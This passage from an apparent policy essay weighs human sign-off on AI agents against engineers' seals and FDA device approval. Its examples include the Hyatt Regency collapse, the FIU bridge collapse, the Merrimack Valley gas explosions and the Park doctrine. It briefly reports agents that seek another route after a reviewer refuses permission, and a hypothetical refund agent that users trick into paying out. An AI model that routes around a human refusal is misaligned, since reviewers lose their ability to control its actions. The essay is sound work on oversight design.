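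*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, suggests that knowing about the danger isn't enough to make people careful. The 147 who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were no more careful in approving agents' actions than the others. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These results may still be consistent with Skitka's finding that training helps, because hearing that agents have caused incidents isn't the same as learning how one's own attention fails. The survey also relies on self-reports.

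*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver, and that companies shouldn't take them as a sign of trust. This matters if a vendor or manager uses the approval record to decide that an agent deserves more freedom. A support worker who has approved 5,000 refunds might have found them all correct, or might have stopped reading after the first hundred. The same study notes that agents are designed to look for another route after someone refuses permission, so a reviewer may have to refuse the same thing several times. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds the problem of anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

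These findings are about per-action approval, but they also matter for the sign-off. An executive who approves the refund agent because a support worker will check every large refund is assuming the checks work. If the worker misses 40% of wrongful refunds, as participants did with overreaching actions, and the agent proposes ten wrongful refunds of $500 a week, the retailer loses about $2,000 a week. The real figure could be much lower or higher, and a month's trial that includes some deliberately wrongful refunds would give a better estimate.

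### From students to executives

Most of the laboratory participants were students or paid volunteers who made many small decisions in an hour or so. An executive approves a launch a few times a year, often after months of work on it, and discusses it with colleagues who have their own reasons to want the launch. The executive has more experience and better advisers than a student, but also has much more to lose by blocking. No experimenter could offer a student a comparable g.

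Professionals don't always react as students do. The pilots show this, and so does *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with managers at an advertising agency. The managers made predictions from their own judgement and from research of varying quality, and some expected to have to account for their predictions. The effects of accountability differed between departments and from laboratory findings, in the latter case considerably, so its effect on a chief executive and a head of safety is hard to predict from experiments on students.

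The auditors in Gujarat are a better comparison because they were professionals whose income depended on their reports, and because some firms worked under two sets of rules in the same year and behaved differently under each. The patent examiners were also doing their normal jobs. But many approvers of AI agents judge a project they helped to start, so they are probably more inclined to approve than auditors and examiners, who judge other people's products.

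Companies could collect much better evidence from their own approvals. A company with 40 agents to approve in a year could choose ten of the files at random and insert one false page in each, such as a load test showing that the daily spending limit failed. An independent colleague would keep a list of the false pages and correct the files before any launch. If approvers noticed only three of the ten pages, the company would know that most of its signatures didn't mean somebody had read the evidence. It could then give a randomly chosen half of the approvers more time and see whether they noticed more of the false pages.

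## Disciplinary records: the licensed engineer's seal

A licensed engineer in the United States approves the plans for a bridge by stamping them with a personal seal. If the engineer sealed them carelessly, a state board can take away the licence, whatever the engineer's employer thinks. Very few people who approve AI agents answer to an outside body like that. The boards' cases and accident investigators' reports also describe in detail what the engineer who sealed a plan had and hadn't checked.

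### What an engineer promises by sealing a plan

The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, lists the usual requirements for an engineer's licence: a four-year engineering degree, an exam on the fundamentals, four years of experience under a licensed engineer, and a second exam on professional practice. Each state makes its own rules, and many draw on the *Model Law* (2023), a template written by NCEES, the national council of licensing boards.

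The most important rule is that engineers may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge", meaning they controlled the engineering decisions, either by making them or by supervising the people who did. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires the engineer to have the authority to change or reject work in progress, and to use that authority throughout. An engineer who first sees the drawings on the day of signing doesn't qualify. Neither would a head of customer service who reads a summary of the refund agent's tests the night before launch. Alabama extends the idea to firms by requiring every branch office that offers engineering to have its own resident engineer in direct control of the work, according to the Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *The Standard* (2025).

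The details vary by state (O'Beirne, 2024, *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals*). Until May 2024, engineers in North Carolina could have responsible charge only over employees (North Carolina Construction News, *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*). Utah's rule lets an engineer seal plans prepared by another licensed professional if the engineer reviews everything thoroughly and makes any necessary corrections (reproduced by Counsel Stack).

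Missouri's board has taken a stricter view. Ott Law's *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent v. Missouri Board of Architects* describes a developer whose architect refused to seal the plans until he received another $17,000. The developer hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, who reviewed, changed and sealed them. Nobody claimed the final plans were substandard, but the board still tried to discipline Bird because he hadn't supervised the earlier work. The board's position seems harsh on Bird, but it makes it harder for a client to replace a signer who refuses, as Thiokol did when Allan McDonald wouldn't sign for the Challenger launch.

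Engineers also have a duty to speak up. According to training slides from North Carolina's transport department, NCDOT (2026), they must act if someone overrules their professional judgement and endangers the public, and must notify the employer, the client and the regulators. The National Society of Professional Engineers has a similar rule in its code of ethics. An engineer who stays silent can face discipline, although the duty to speak up doesn't include the power to veto a decision.

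Boards can reprimand, fine, suspend or expel engineers. Under the Florida Administrative Code, penalties for failing to sign, seal or date documents range from a reprimand, a $1,000 fine and a year's probation to a $5,000 fine and loss of the licence. The fines are small, so the main threat is to the engineer's livelihood. Injured people can also sue the engineer. vLex's *Alternate Theories of Liability* reports that some have argued a seal on a drawing is enough by itself to make an engineer liable.

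### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways, one above the other, fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of two engineers and their firm's certificate, and they appealed. The Missouri Court of Appeals' ruling in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) explains what each engineer did.

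The structural drawings carried the seal of Jack Gillum, the firm's president. Daniel Duncan ran the project under him. In their design, six steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway and down to the lower one, and each walkway had its own connections to the rods. Havens, the company making the steelwork, had trouble fabricating this and proposed one set of rods from the ceiling to the upper walkway and a second set from there to the lower one. The lower walkway then hung from the upper one, so the upper connections had to carry twice the load.

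The connections were too weak even before the change. Federal investigators found that the connections Duncan drew had 60% of the strength the building code required, and the ones Havens built had 31%.

Nobody had properly designed these connections. Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design them, but Havens assumed Duncan had done so because his drawings looked finished. When a technician at Gillum's firm asked about the second set of rods, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept." The court found that he had also assured an architect that the new arrangement was safe, without having done the necessary calculations. The firm's procedures required a detailed check of connections like these, but Duncan and Gillum approved Havens's drawings without one.

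The engineers had another chance to find the mistake when the atrium's roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid their firm extra to recheck the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel personally. The firm checked only the roof steel, then reported that the walkways were satisfactory. The walkways fell about a year after the hotel was finished.

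#### Why Gillum couldn't pass on the responsibility

Gillum argued that he couldn't answer for Havens's drawings because he had no authority over the people who made them. This is a version of the principle that authority and liability should go together. The court rejected his argument. Under Missouri law, his seal made him responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a sealed statement excluding particular documents, and he hadn't. The court called this a "non-delegable duty". The engineers' custom of leaving such connections to the steel company was no defence. The ruling seems fair to me, because Havens had to send its drawings to Gillum's firm for approval, and he could have refused to approve them.

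Engineers in Missouri can still limit what they answer for. The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used* lets them specify which documents a seal covers and disclaim responsibility for the rest. The retailer could copy this on its approval form. If the head of customer service approved only the refund policy and the expected losses, it would be clear that someone else still had to approve the agent's access to the payment system.

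The court also held that the two engineers would have been subject to discipline even if the walkways had never fallen, because their breach was in approving the design. This is Rosenbacke and colleagues' rule of judging the decision instead of the outcome. The standard was gross negligence, which the court took to mean "conscious indifference to a professional duty", so an honest mistake wouldn't have cost them their licences. But the board filed its complaint in 1984, after the walkways had fallen and 114 people had died, and it might otherwise never have heard of the missing calculations.

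### A cheaper, quicker check in Florida

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a busy road. One worker and five people in cars died. The NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) found that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the load on a critical joint and overestimated its strength.

An independent check should have caught this. State rules required an outside firm to verify the design with its own methods because the bridge was an unusual type. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices and hadn't budgeted for an outside firm. After the state objected in June 2016, FIGG asked for bids. The firm Louis Berger bid $110,000 for ten weeks of work, while two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. In August, Louis Berger agreed to do it for $61,000 in seven weeks.

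The contract still covered the same work, but Louis Berger didn't do all of it. Its engineer modelled the finished bridge as a single structure. He did not analyse the stages of construction or the joints, one of which failed while the bridge was being built. He told investigators that he had initially suggested analysing the joints, but that FIGG hadn't agreed to the time and money.

Louis Berger nevertheless sent signed and sealed letters certifying that it had independently verified the plans and that they met the requirements. A reader could not have known from the letters that any analysis was missing. FIGG chose and paid its own checker, much as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

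Florida's transport department had several chances to notice the problem. In 2013 it had refused to approve Louis Berger for complex concrete bridges, but its website mistakenly listed the firm as approved, and nobody asked to see the approval letter. The department also accepted nearly finished plans without the checker's comments. Its manual required an independent verification of the design but didn't specifically mention the forces at every joint. The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if the manual had mentioned them.

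#### Everyone saw the cracks

The checker's failure didn't have to be fatal, because the bridge began to crack about three weeks before it fell. Some cracks were more than 40 times wider than engineers usually accept. FIGG decided to retighten steel rods inside the damaged part of the bridge. The NTSB considered this a design change that needed an independent review and an engineer's seal, but it got neither. On the morning of the collapse, FIGG presented the plan to the university, the builder, the state and the firm inspecting the construction, and none of them closed the road.

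Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought each organisation had told itself that the engineer in charge must be right, and that "if anything bad happens – it's on him." If that's correct, having one clearly responsible person made everyone else less careful. A company that names an owner for every AI agent runs the same risk. A support worker who notices strange refunds may assume the owner has already looked into them. Cuneo and colleagues' rule that staff may suspend an agent without going back to the approver would reduce this risk.

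FIGG's engineer in charge, Denny Pate, gave up his Florida licence and his right to apply for another (notice from the state's engineering board, FBPE, *W. Denny Pate*). In 2021, the federal government barred FIGG from federally funded projects until 2029 (CBS News, *FIU bridge collapse leads to legal fight*). FIGG had said that the builder damaged the bridge while moving it and didn't convey how serious the cracks were (ENR, *Judge Rejects FIGG's Motion to Halt 10-Year Debarment*). The NTSB rejected construction flaws as a cause (Equipment World, *Engineer of collapsed Miami bridge removed from Texas bridge project*). The builder still agreed to a $103 million settlement with the victims and their families, while FIGG settled for an undisclosed amount.

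### The gas plans that nobody had to seal

In September 2018, gas explosions and fires in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts killed one person and sent at least 21 to hospital, according to ISHN. Columbia Gas was replacing old iron pipes. Regulators controlled the flow of high-pressure gas into the low-pressure pipes that served homes, using small sensing lines to measure the pressure. The crew disconnected an iron pipe that still had the sensing lines attached. As the pressure in the disconnected pipe fell, the regulators opened fully and sent far too much gas into homes.

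The crew had followed its instructions, which didn't say to move the sensing lines. The engineer who wrote the plan didn't yet have enough experience to take the licence exam. Two licensed engineers, one of them the director of field engineering, signed off on the project. Neither had responsible charge of it, and both told the NTSB that they didn't review every step. A construction leader who knew that the lines had to be moved signed three reviews of the plan without objecting. The department that maintained the regulators didn't take part in any of the reviews.

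Massachusetts law exempted utilities from needing a licensed engineer's seal. In November, the NTSB recommended ending the exemption, and the governor signed a law on 31 December. The Legislature's *Bill H.5005* covers only gas work that could pose a material risk to public safety. Under the resulting *Section 148* (2022) of the Massachusetts General Laws, the company keeps the sealed plans, but the state can audit them.

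The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Order Adopting Final Regulations* (2021) set out the detailed rules almost three years later. The engineer must understand the particular company's pipes and may stamp only plans for a specific site. Gas companies asked to be able to seek exceptions for whole types of work, but the department allows exceptions only for specific incidents. An equivalent rule for AI would prevent a company from approving "customer-service agents" in general and then launching twenty of them.

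Columbia Gas's parent company, NiSource, also began requiring seals on complex projects across its business. It left out many routine jobs because it thought sealing them all would take too long. That is a sensible compromise as long as somebody competent decides which jobs are routine. The director said he didn't carefully review each step of routine work, which in his view included the iron pipe replacement that caused the explosions.

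The NTSB thought a fuller review by all the departments and a seal would probably have caught the missing step. This seems plausible, but it's less certain that the seal would have helped. Two licensed engineers had already seen the plan, and a seal would have helped only if it had made one of them read every step. That isn't guaranteed. In Florida, an engineer sealed a certificate for work he hadn't finished.

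### Most company engineers have no licence

The NTSB counted 34 states besides Massachusetts where utilities could do engineering work that affects public safety without a licensed engineer's approval. Many states also have a broader industrial exemption for employees who work on their own company's products. The Missouri law in the Hyatt case exempted manufacturers' full-time employees, and the court thought the exemption probably covered engineers at a steel company like Havens.

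The usual justification is that the manufacturer already answers for its products, so the state needn't supervise each employee. Most engineers at American companies therefore never need a licence. The retailer's software engineers don't need one to build the refund agent, and neither do the people at OpenAI or Anthropic who train its model.

After the Merrimack Valley gas explosions, the NTSB urged the 34 states with a licensing exemption for gas projects to end it. An official pointed out that every state requires a licence to cut hair, according to CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions*. The National Society of Professional Engineers opposes these exemptions and had spent several weeks discussing licensing with NTSB staff (NSPE's *After Disaster, Massachusetts Funds Gas Pipeline Study*). The society knows the subject well, but its members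 would also get more work if the exemptions ended.

#### The exam that hardly anyone took

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The national council of licensing boards introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 so that other states could do the same. When the council announced in 2018 that it would drop the exam, only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. The council gave the exam for the last time in April 2019.

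This probably reflects the exemption more than the value of a licence. Software engineers at ordinary companies could do the same job for the same pay without spending months preparing for an exam. Civil engineers get licences because cities won't accept building plans without a seal, but hardly any customer or authority asks for a seal on software.

### Should the people who build agents need a licence?

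A licence would make it easier for an engineer to refuse a manager's order to approve an untested agent. The engineer could reply that signing might end their career, and the manager couldn't get an unlicensed colleague to sign instead. The duty to report danger could also cover cases too small for the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, such as an agent that wrongly cut off a hospital's electricity.

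The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999. It considered licensing premature and thought it wouldn't make software more reliable. One reason was that there was no agreed body of knowledge to test people on. The IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, has since compiled a guide to software engineering and updated it in 2024. But knowing established software practice doesn't let anyone predict what an AI agent that handles refunds will do when a customer tries a new trick.

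Licensing could also give false assurance, because the public might trust an agent that a licensed engineer had approved even if the exam had tested little that would help the engineer judge it. Licences also keep people out of an occupation. A 2015 White House report on licensed occupations found that licensing raised prices by 3 to 16% and that most studies found no improvement in quality or safety. Those studies mostly covered very different jobs, so they are only weak evidence about engineers. Even so, a long exam process would be a problem in a field where the relevant skills change every year.

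An engineer at the retailer can't change or reject the supplier's model while the supplier is training it, so under a responsible charge rule like Nebraska's, the engineer couldn't honestly seal the whole agent.

A seal on only part of the agent would be easier to justify. A licensed engineer could approve the agent's permissions, spending limits and off switch, and disclaim responsibility for the model, as Missouri law lets engineers do for other people's drawings. The sealed parts are ordinary software that an engineer can test thoroughly, and they would have stopped the $60,000 loss. I think a partial seal is more promising than a licence for "AI engineers", which would have to cover everything from training models to writing a refund agent's instructions.

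### Whether seals prevent failures

The three disasters don't show whether seals work. Engineers had sealed the Hyatt drawings and the Florida certificates, but nobody had sealed the gas plans. Nearly every large American building and bridge has sealed plans, so most of those that collapse will have them too. Collapses are rare, but that is partly because of building codes, inspectors, insurers and better materials.

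Disciplinary records don't give a failure rate either. A state that disciplines many engineers may have bad engineers or a diligent board. Boards also miss misconduct for years. ENR's *Florida Board* reports that, according to the board, a building inspector forged his engineer father's signature hundreds of times. The father had died in 2018. The son can appeal the findings, but if they are right, many people accepted the signatures without checking that the father was alive.

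The gas exemptions would allow a better test, because researchers could compare accident rates in states with and without them. If each state without a seal requirement had one serious gas accident every five years, and a seal would prevent half of them, 16 such states would have about 32 accidents over ten years without the requirement and 16 with it, a difference large enough to notice. The researchers would have to allow for the age of the pipes, since old iron pipes are more common in some states than others. A stronger study, which nobody appears to have published, would follow Massachusetts and similar states before and after the 2018 law.

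For now, the evidence for seals is more modest. After the Hyatt collapse, the board could identify the engineer whose seal was on the drawings and take away his licence, even though he blamed another company. This is good evidence that a seal makes it easier to hold an engineer accountable, but much weaker evidence that it makes the engineer check the connections.

### What an agent's approver doesn't have

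A seal depends partly on an outside body that can remove the right to practise, which a company can't create by adding a signature line to a form. If the retailer dismisses its head of customer service, that person can approve agents for a competitor the following week. British financial regulators come closer to such a body, since senior managers need their approval and can be banned. People without a licence can also be held responsible. American medical-device executives, for example, can face criminal charges. But a licensing board also helps an honest engineer who wants to refuse, whereas the threat of prosecution may mainly encourage people to avoid signing.

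Engineers also have accepted standards to check a design against. Investigators could calculate that the Hyatt connections had 31% of the required strength because the Kansas City building code set the requirement. No code specifies how many wrongful refunds an agent may pay, or how many times a tester must try to trick it. The retailer must set its own limits, and its approver can't point to an outside rule when a manager wants to loosen them. Bridge engineers have a milder version of this problem with new designs. The NTSB found that the national and state manuals gave no specific guidance on backup supports in concrete bridges like the one in Miami, and FIGG wrongly judged that its design had enough of them.

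The sealed design must also stay fixed. A steel rod doesn't change when its manufacturer releases a new version, and if somebody changes a building's design, as at the Hyatt, an engineer is supposed to check it again. The refund agent's model and instructions can both change after the sign-off. The retailer could copy part of the engineers' system by insisting on a fixed version of the model. But suppliers eventually withdraw old models, so the approver would have to repeat the tests each time, perhaps several times a year, while a structural engineer may seal a building once and never have to approve it again.

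## Regulatory records: sign-off and personal liability for medical devices

Medical devices resemble AI agents more closely than bridges do. Many contain software that the manufacturer keeps changing after launch, and the people who approve them usually have no professional licence that could be revoked. In the United States, though, companies can't sell most of the riskier devices until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes them, and a few executives have gone to prison over products their companies shouldn't have sold.

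### The signatures on one device

Suppose a company develops software that reads chest X-rays and moves patients with a possible collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's list. If the software misses a collapsed lung, the patient stays in the ordinary queue, possibly for hours. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and this one would probably fall into class II, the middle one.

The company has to follow quality rules that changed on 2 February 2026. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) replaced most of the agency's own text with ISO 13485, an international standard that many other countries already use. The design requirements apply to every class II and class III device and, according to *Quality Management System Regulation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, to the lowest-risk devices if they run on software. Congress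 gave the FDA power over design in 1990, after findings that faulty design had caused a significant proportion of recalls.

Between the first specification and the first update, the company needs at least six approvals:

| Stage | Who approves | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Someone the company authorises | What the software must do, such as flag 95% of collapsed lungs within two minutes |
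| Finished design | Someone the company authorises | The design meets the requirements |
| Application to the FDA | A responsible person at the company | The data are truthful and leave out nothing important |
| FDA decision | An FDA official | The company may sell the device |
| Release | A person whose identity the company records | This version passed its checks |
| Each later change | Someone the company authorises | The company has tested the change and its effect on the rest of the device |

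Where the standard requires a company to approve a document, the FDA expects a date and a signature, which can be electronic. The FDA had proposed requiring a signature from everyone who approved any record, but dropped the proposal after companies complained that it seemed stricter than the old rules.

Between setting the requirements and finishing the design, the company also holds design reviews, meetings at which staff check the work so far. Under the old rules, each review had to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The new rules omit this requirement. They call for representatives of the departments concerned and other specialists, and let the company choose them. The FDA says this flexibility lets companies balance their staffing against the "important contribution of independent review". It helps a start-up where all four employees worked on the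 software, but it also applies to a manufacturer with 10,000 employees, which doesn't need it.

The new rules also make the approvers easier to question, because FDA inspectors can now read a company's management reviews, internal audits and supplier audits, which the old rules exempted. Several companies had argued that the exemption helped to keep these reports complete and useful. The FDA replied that foreign regulators could already read them. A manager who expects an inspector to read the minutes may indeed leave out the most embarrassing doubts, but a review that no outsider can read is a poor way to hold anyone accountable. Inspectors began using a new procedure on the day the rules took effect, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*.

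FDA rules now make "top management" responsible for the whole quality system. The term comes from the international standards and replaces "management with executive responsibility", but the FDA says its expectations of executives haven't changed. If the company breaks the rules, the FDA can act against the device and "any person responsible for the failure to comply".

The quality rules don't bind companies that make only components. If the X-ray company bought its AI model from a supplier, it would have to assess that supplier in proportion to the risk. The FDA warns that a supplier's certificate alone may not be enough. The retailer also relies on a supplier for the model in its refund agent, but no rule requires it to assess that supplier.

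The FDA's approach to labels could also help the retailer. Manufacturers may use automatic readers to check labels, but a person must then examine at least a representative sample, because these readers have missed errors that later led to recalls. A support worker who carefully checked 20 randomly chosen refunds a day might learn more about the agent than one who clicked through 400.

### What the FDA's yes covers

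The X-ray company would probably apply for 510(k) clearance. It would have to show that its software is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, but it generally wouldn't have to run a new trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* criticises this route because a device can get clearance by resembling an older one that nobody tested thoroughly either. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, where the company must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predecessor.

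Class III devices, such as heart valves, usually need premarket approval. The company must provide scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective. The FDA usually inspects the factory as well.

A company's 510(k) application must include a statement that, to the best of the signer's knowledge, the information is truthful and accurate and omits no material fact. The FDA wants a responsible person from the company to sign it and won't accept a consultant's signature. This promise is narrower than an engineer's seal because the signer vouches for the information given to the FDA but doesn't promise to have supervised the design.

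Under FDA rules, clearance isn't official approval of a device, and a company breaks the law if it suggests otherwise. The company still has to investigate complaints, report deaths and serious injuries, and decide whether a change is big enough to need a new application.

Premarket approval, the stricter review, protects a company from more patient lawsuits than clearance does. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over the design of a cleared pacemaker part. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most such claims against devices with premarket approval, because a jury could otherwise demand a different design from the one the FDA had approved. Some injured patients therefore have no claim against the company, which makes it more important that the FDA gets these decisions right. Neither clearance nor premarket approval protects executives from prosecution.

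### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A company normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which a company may want to retrain every few months. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan.

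The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides the plan into a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The X-ray company might get permission to retrain its software on images from new brands of scanner. If it wanted the software to look for tumours too, it would have to apply again, because that would change what the device is for.

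The retailer could write a similar plan when it approves the refund agent in September:

| Planned change | What the agent must pass first | When to reverse the change |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the same supplier's model | 1,000 old claims with known answers, and 300 attempts to trick it into paying | Wrongful refunds exceed $3,000 a month |
| Edits to the instructions that don't change who qualifies for a refund | The same tests | The same |
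| A rise in the limit from $100 to $150 | Three months of losses under $3,000, then a test of the daily limit under heavy load | The same, or any day's refunds exceed $5,000 |

The agent must resist all 300 tricks. If it does, the retailer can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 similar attempts would succeed. The one-in-100 figure is 3 ÷ 300, a standard approximation for tests with no failures. It doesn't apply to tricks unlike the ones in the test, so the testers need to keep adding new ones.

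The risk assessment should cover combinations of changes. A new model and a friendlier set of instructions might each pass alone but together make the agent pay out too much. The retailer should also compare every version with the September agent, not only with the version before it.

Under this plan, the supplier's October update could go ahead after the tests. The November edit that made the agent sound more generous could too, if the agent still paid the right people. The December tool for issuing store credit isn't in the plan, so it would need a new sign-off. The switch to the finance team's shared account would need one too. The supplier would also have to stop updating the model without notice, because the retailer can't test a change it doesn't know about.

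The third row is consistent with Cuneo and colleagues' rule that any expansion needs a new decision, because the approver made that decision in September, before anyone was impatient for the higher limit. A temperature limit set in the same way would have helped Thiokol's engineers.

Plans like this leave the company to judge its own test results. The FDA reviews the tests and pass marks in advance, but doesn't approve each update. A retailer has even less outside supervision, so somebody other than the team that wants the change should run the tests.

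### Convicting an executive who didn't know

Joseph Dotterweich was president of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded. A jury couldn't agree on whether the company was guilty but convicted Dotterweich. There was no proof that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It held that a conviction under the food and drug law doesn't require awareness of wrongdoing, and that anyone with a "responsible share" in an illegal shipment can be guilty.

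The better-known case concerns John Park, president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found evidence of rodents in Acme's Baltimore warehouse, and the FDA wrote again. Park asked the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore vice president was investigating and would correct the problem. Park testified that he didn't think he could have done anything more constructive. When inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents and some contaminated food.

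The jury convicted Park on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors must show that the executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that the executive failed to do so. The executive can offer evidence in defense that they were powerless to prevent the violation, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executive had that power.

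This rule is called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or the Park doctrine. It applies to misdemeanours, which carry up to a year in prison for a first offence. The legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2025) explains that a felony for this kind of violation requires intent to defraud or mislead.

#### Is this fair?

Justice Frank Murphy dissented in Dotterweich's case, writing that "guilt is personal". He accepted that a company president might be answerable to the company and its shareholders for negligence. But he thought a court shouldn't convict someone of a crime he neither took part in nor knew about, unless Congress had clearly authorized it.

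The majority admitted that the law could cause hardship, but thought Congress had chosen to place it on executives, who can at least find out what the company is shipping, rather than on customers, who can't test every medicine they buy. In Park's case, the Court added that executives take these jobs voluntarily, and that the duty was "no more stringent than the public has a right to expect".

This reply is convincing for Park, who was fined $250 and had been warned about another warehouse a year earlier. It is weaker when the punishment is prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an Iowa egg company whose eggs had made many people ill with salmonella. Prosecutors had agreed that they had found no one at the company who knew at the time that the eggs were contaminated. The executives knew about earlier problems on their farms, so they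 weren't simply unlucky, but Murphy's objection applies much more strongly to them than to Park.

Another argument for the Park doctrine is that it gives executives a practical reason to ask about problems, because ignorance isn't a defence. If prosecutors had to prove knowledge, a cautious executive might avoid asking. The requirement that the executive had real authority also protects, at least in principle, people like the support worker who clicks through refunds.

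The doctrine covers food, drugs, cosmetics and devices, so the person who approves the X-ray software could face charges under it, but the person who approves the refund agent could not.

### The Synthes bone cement

Norian, a subsidiary of the medical-device company Synthes, made bone cement. From 2002 to 2004 the companies promoted it for a type of spinal fracture common in elderly people, although its FDA-cleared label warned against this use. Before the marketing started, pilot studies had shown that the cement caused clots in human blood in a test tube. In a pig, such clots lodged in the lungs. The companies had surgeons try the cement on patients without the FDA's permission for a clinical trial.

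According to the Department of Justice's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011), Synthes stopped marketing the cement for these fractures only after a third patient died on the operating table, in January 2004. It didn't recall the product, which would have meant telling the FDA about the deaths. It then made false statements to FDA inspectors.

Four executives each pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour. The judge fined each of them $100,000 and sent them to prison:

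| Executive | Job | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Huggins | President of Synthes North America | 9 months |
| Thomas Higgins | Head of the spine division | 9 months |
| Richard Bohner | Vice president of operations | 8 months |
| John Walsh | Head of regulatory affairs | 5 months |

The case is often associated with the Park doctrine, which made the convictions easier because prosecutors didn't have to prove intent. But the judge chose prison because of what the executives had done, so the case isn't an example of punishing executives who didn't know about the scheme. He said it wasn't a Park case in the traditional sense "because the decision-makers are here" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fourth ex-Synthes executive sentenced in illegal use of bone cements* (2011)). In a separate filing, he wrote that Higgins had "personally participated" in the scheme (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge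 reaffirms 9 month sentence of Synthes executive* (2011)).

Synthes paid $24.3 million to settle the charges and had to sell Norian, for about the same amount. Johnson & Johnson had meanwhile agreed to buy Synthes for $21.3 billion, so the payment was about 0.1% of the company's price. The executives went to prison, and the government also barred them from federal healthcare programmes, as Gaffney (2012) reports in *Four Former Executives Barred from Federal Programs for Unauthorized Human Testing*. Since much of the American device industry depends on money from those programmes, such a ban can end a career, which makes it the closest thing in this field to losing an engineer's licence.

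### How often prosecutors use the doctrine

Nobody seems to have published an agreed count of these cases. The law firm Skadden (2018) describes them as rare in the three decades after Park. The cases returned in the late 2000s, when executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty. Prosecutors didn't claim that the executives had known about the company's violations, but the executives paid $34.5 million between them and were banned from federal healthcare programmes. In 2010 the head of the FDA promised to seek more misdemeanour prosecutions.

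Lawyers differ on how often prosecutors went on to use the doctrine. Hogan Lovells' *White House issues executive order limiting criminal enforcement of regulatory offenses* says that they used it "regularly" over the past decade. In *No Walk in the Park*, Wasserstein and Ellison (2022), who write for a blog on FDA law, discuss a medical journal article that reported finding only a "handful" of criminal cases and argued for more. They disagreed that more were needed. Part of the difference may come from counting cases like Synthes, where the executives were personally involved.

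The doctrine is probably less of a threat now. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order on regulatory crimes, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes offences that require no proof of bad intent as "generally disfavored". The law firm Sidley (2025) notes that the order does not change the law, but also reports that the Justice Department planned to disband the branch that had brought many of these cases.

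Prosecutors still pursue executives who conceal a medical device's faults. Executives at Magellan Diagnostics, whose devices measured lead in blood, hid from customers and the FDA that the devices could give falsely low results on blood from a vein. One of the devices accounted for more than half of all American blood lead tests from 2013 to 2017. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements*, a judge sentenced the chief executive to a year of home detention in October 2025 and the chief operating officer to nine months. The head of quality and regulatory affairs got a year's probation, half of it in home detention. The department says the company had to pay a $21.8 million fine, $10.9 million in forfeiture and at least $9.3 million to patients.

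In *United States v. Winslow*, Johnson, a former FDA enforcement lawyer, presents the Magellan cases as proof that the government still relies on Park. The Park label doesn't fit them very well. All three executives pleaded guilty to felonies in March 2025, before Trump's order. Two pleaded guilty to selling misbranded devices and one to making false statements. An honest executive who missed a fault would learn little about their own risk from these cases.

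### Europe's responsible person

Synthes's head of regulatory affairs went to prison, and Magellan's pleaded guilty to a felony. The EU gives people in similar jobs some protection if they resist their bosses. Article 15 of its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires every manufacturer to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance".

This person needs a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science, plus a year's experience in device regulation or quality management. Four years of such experience can replace the degree. A small company may use an outside expert if that expert is permanently and continuously available.

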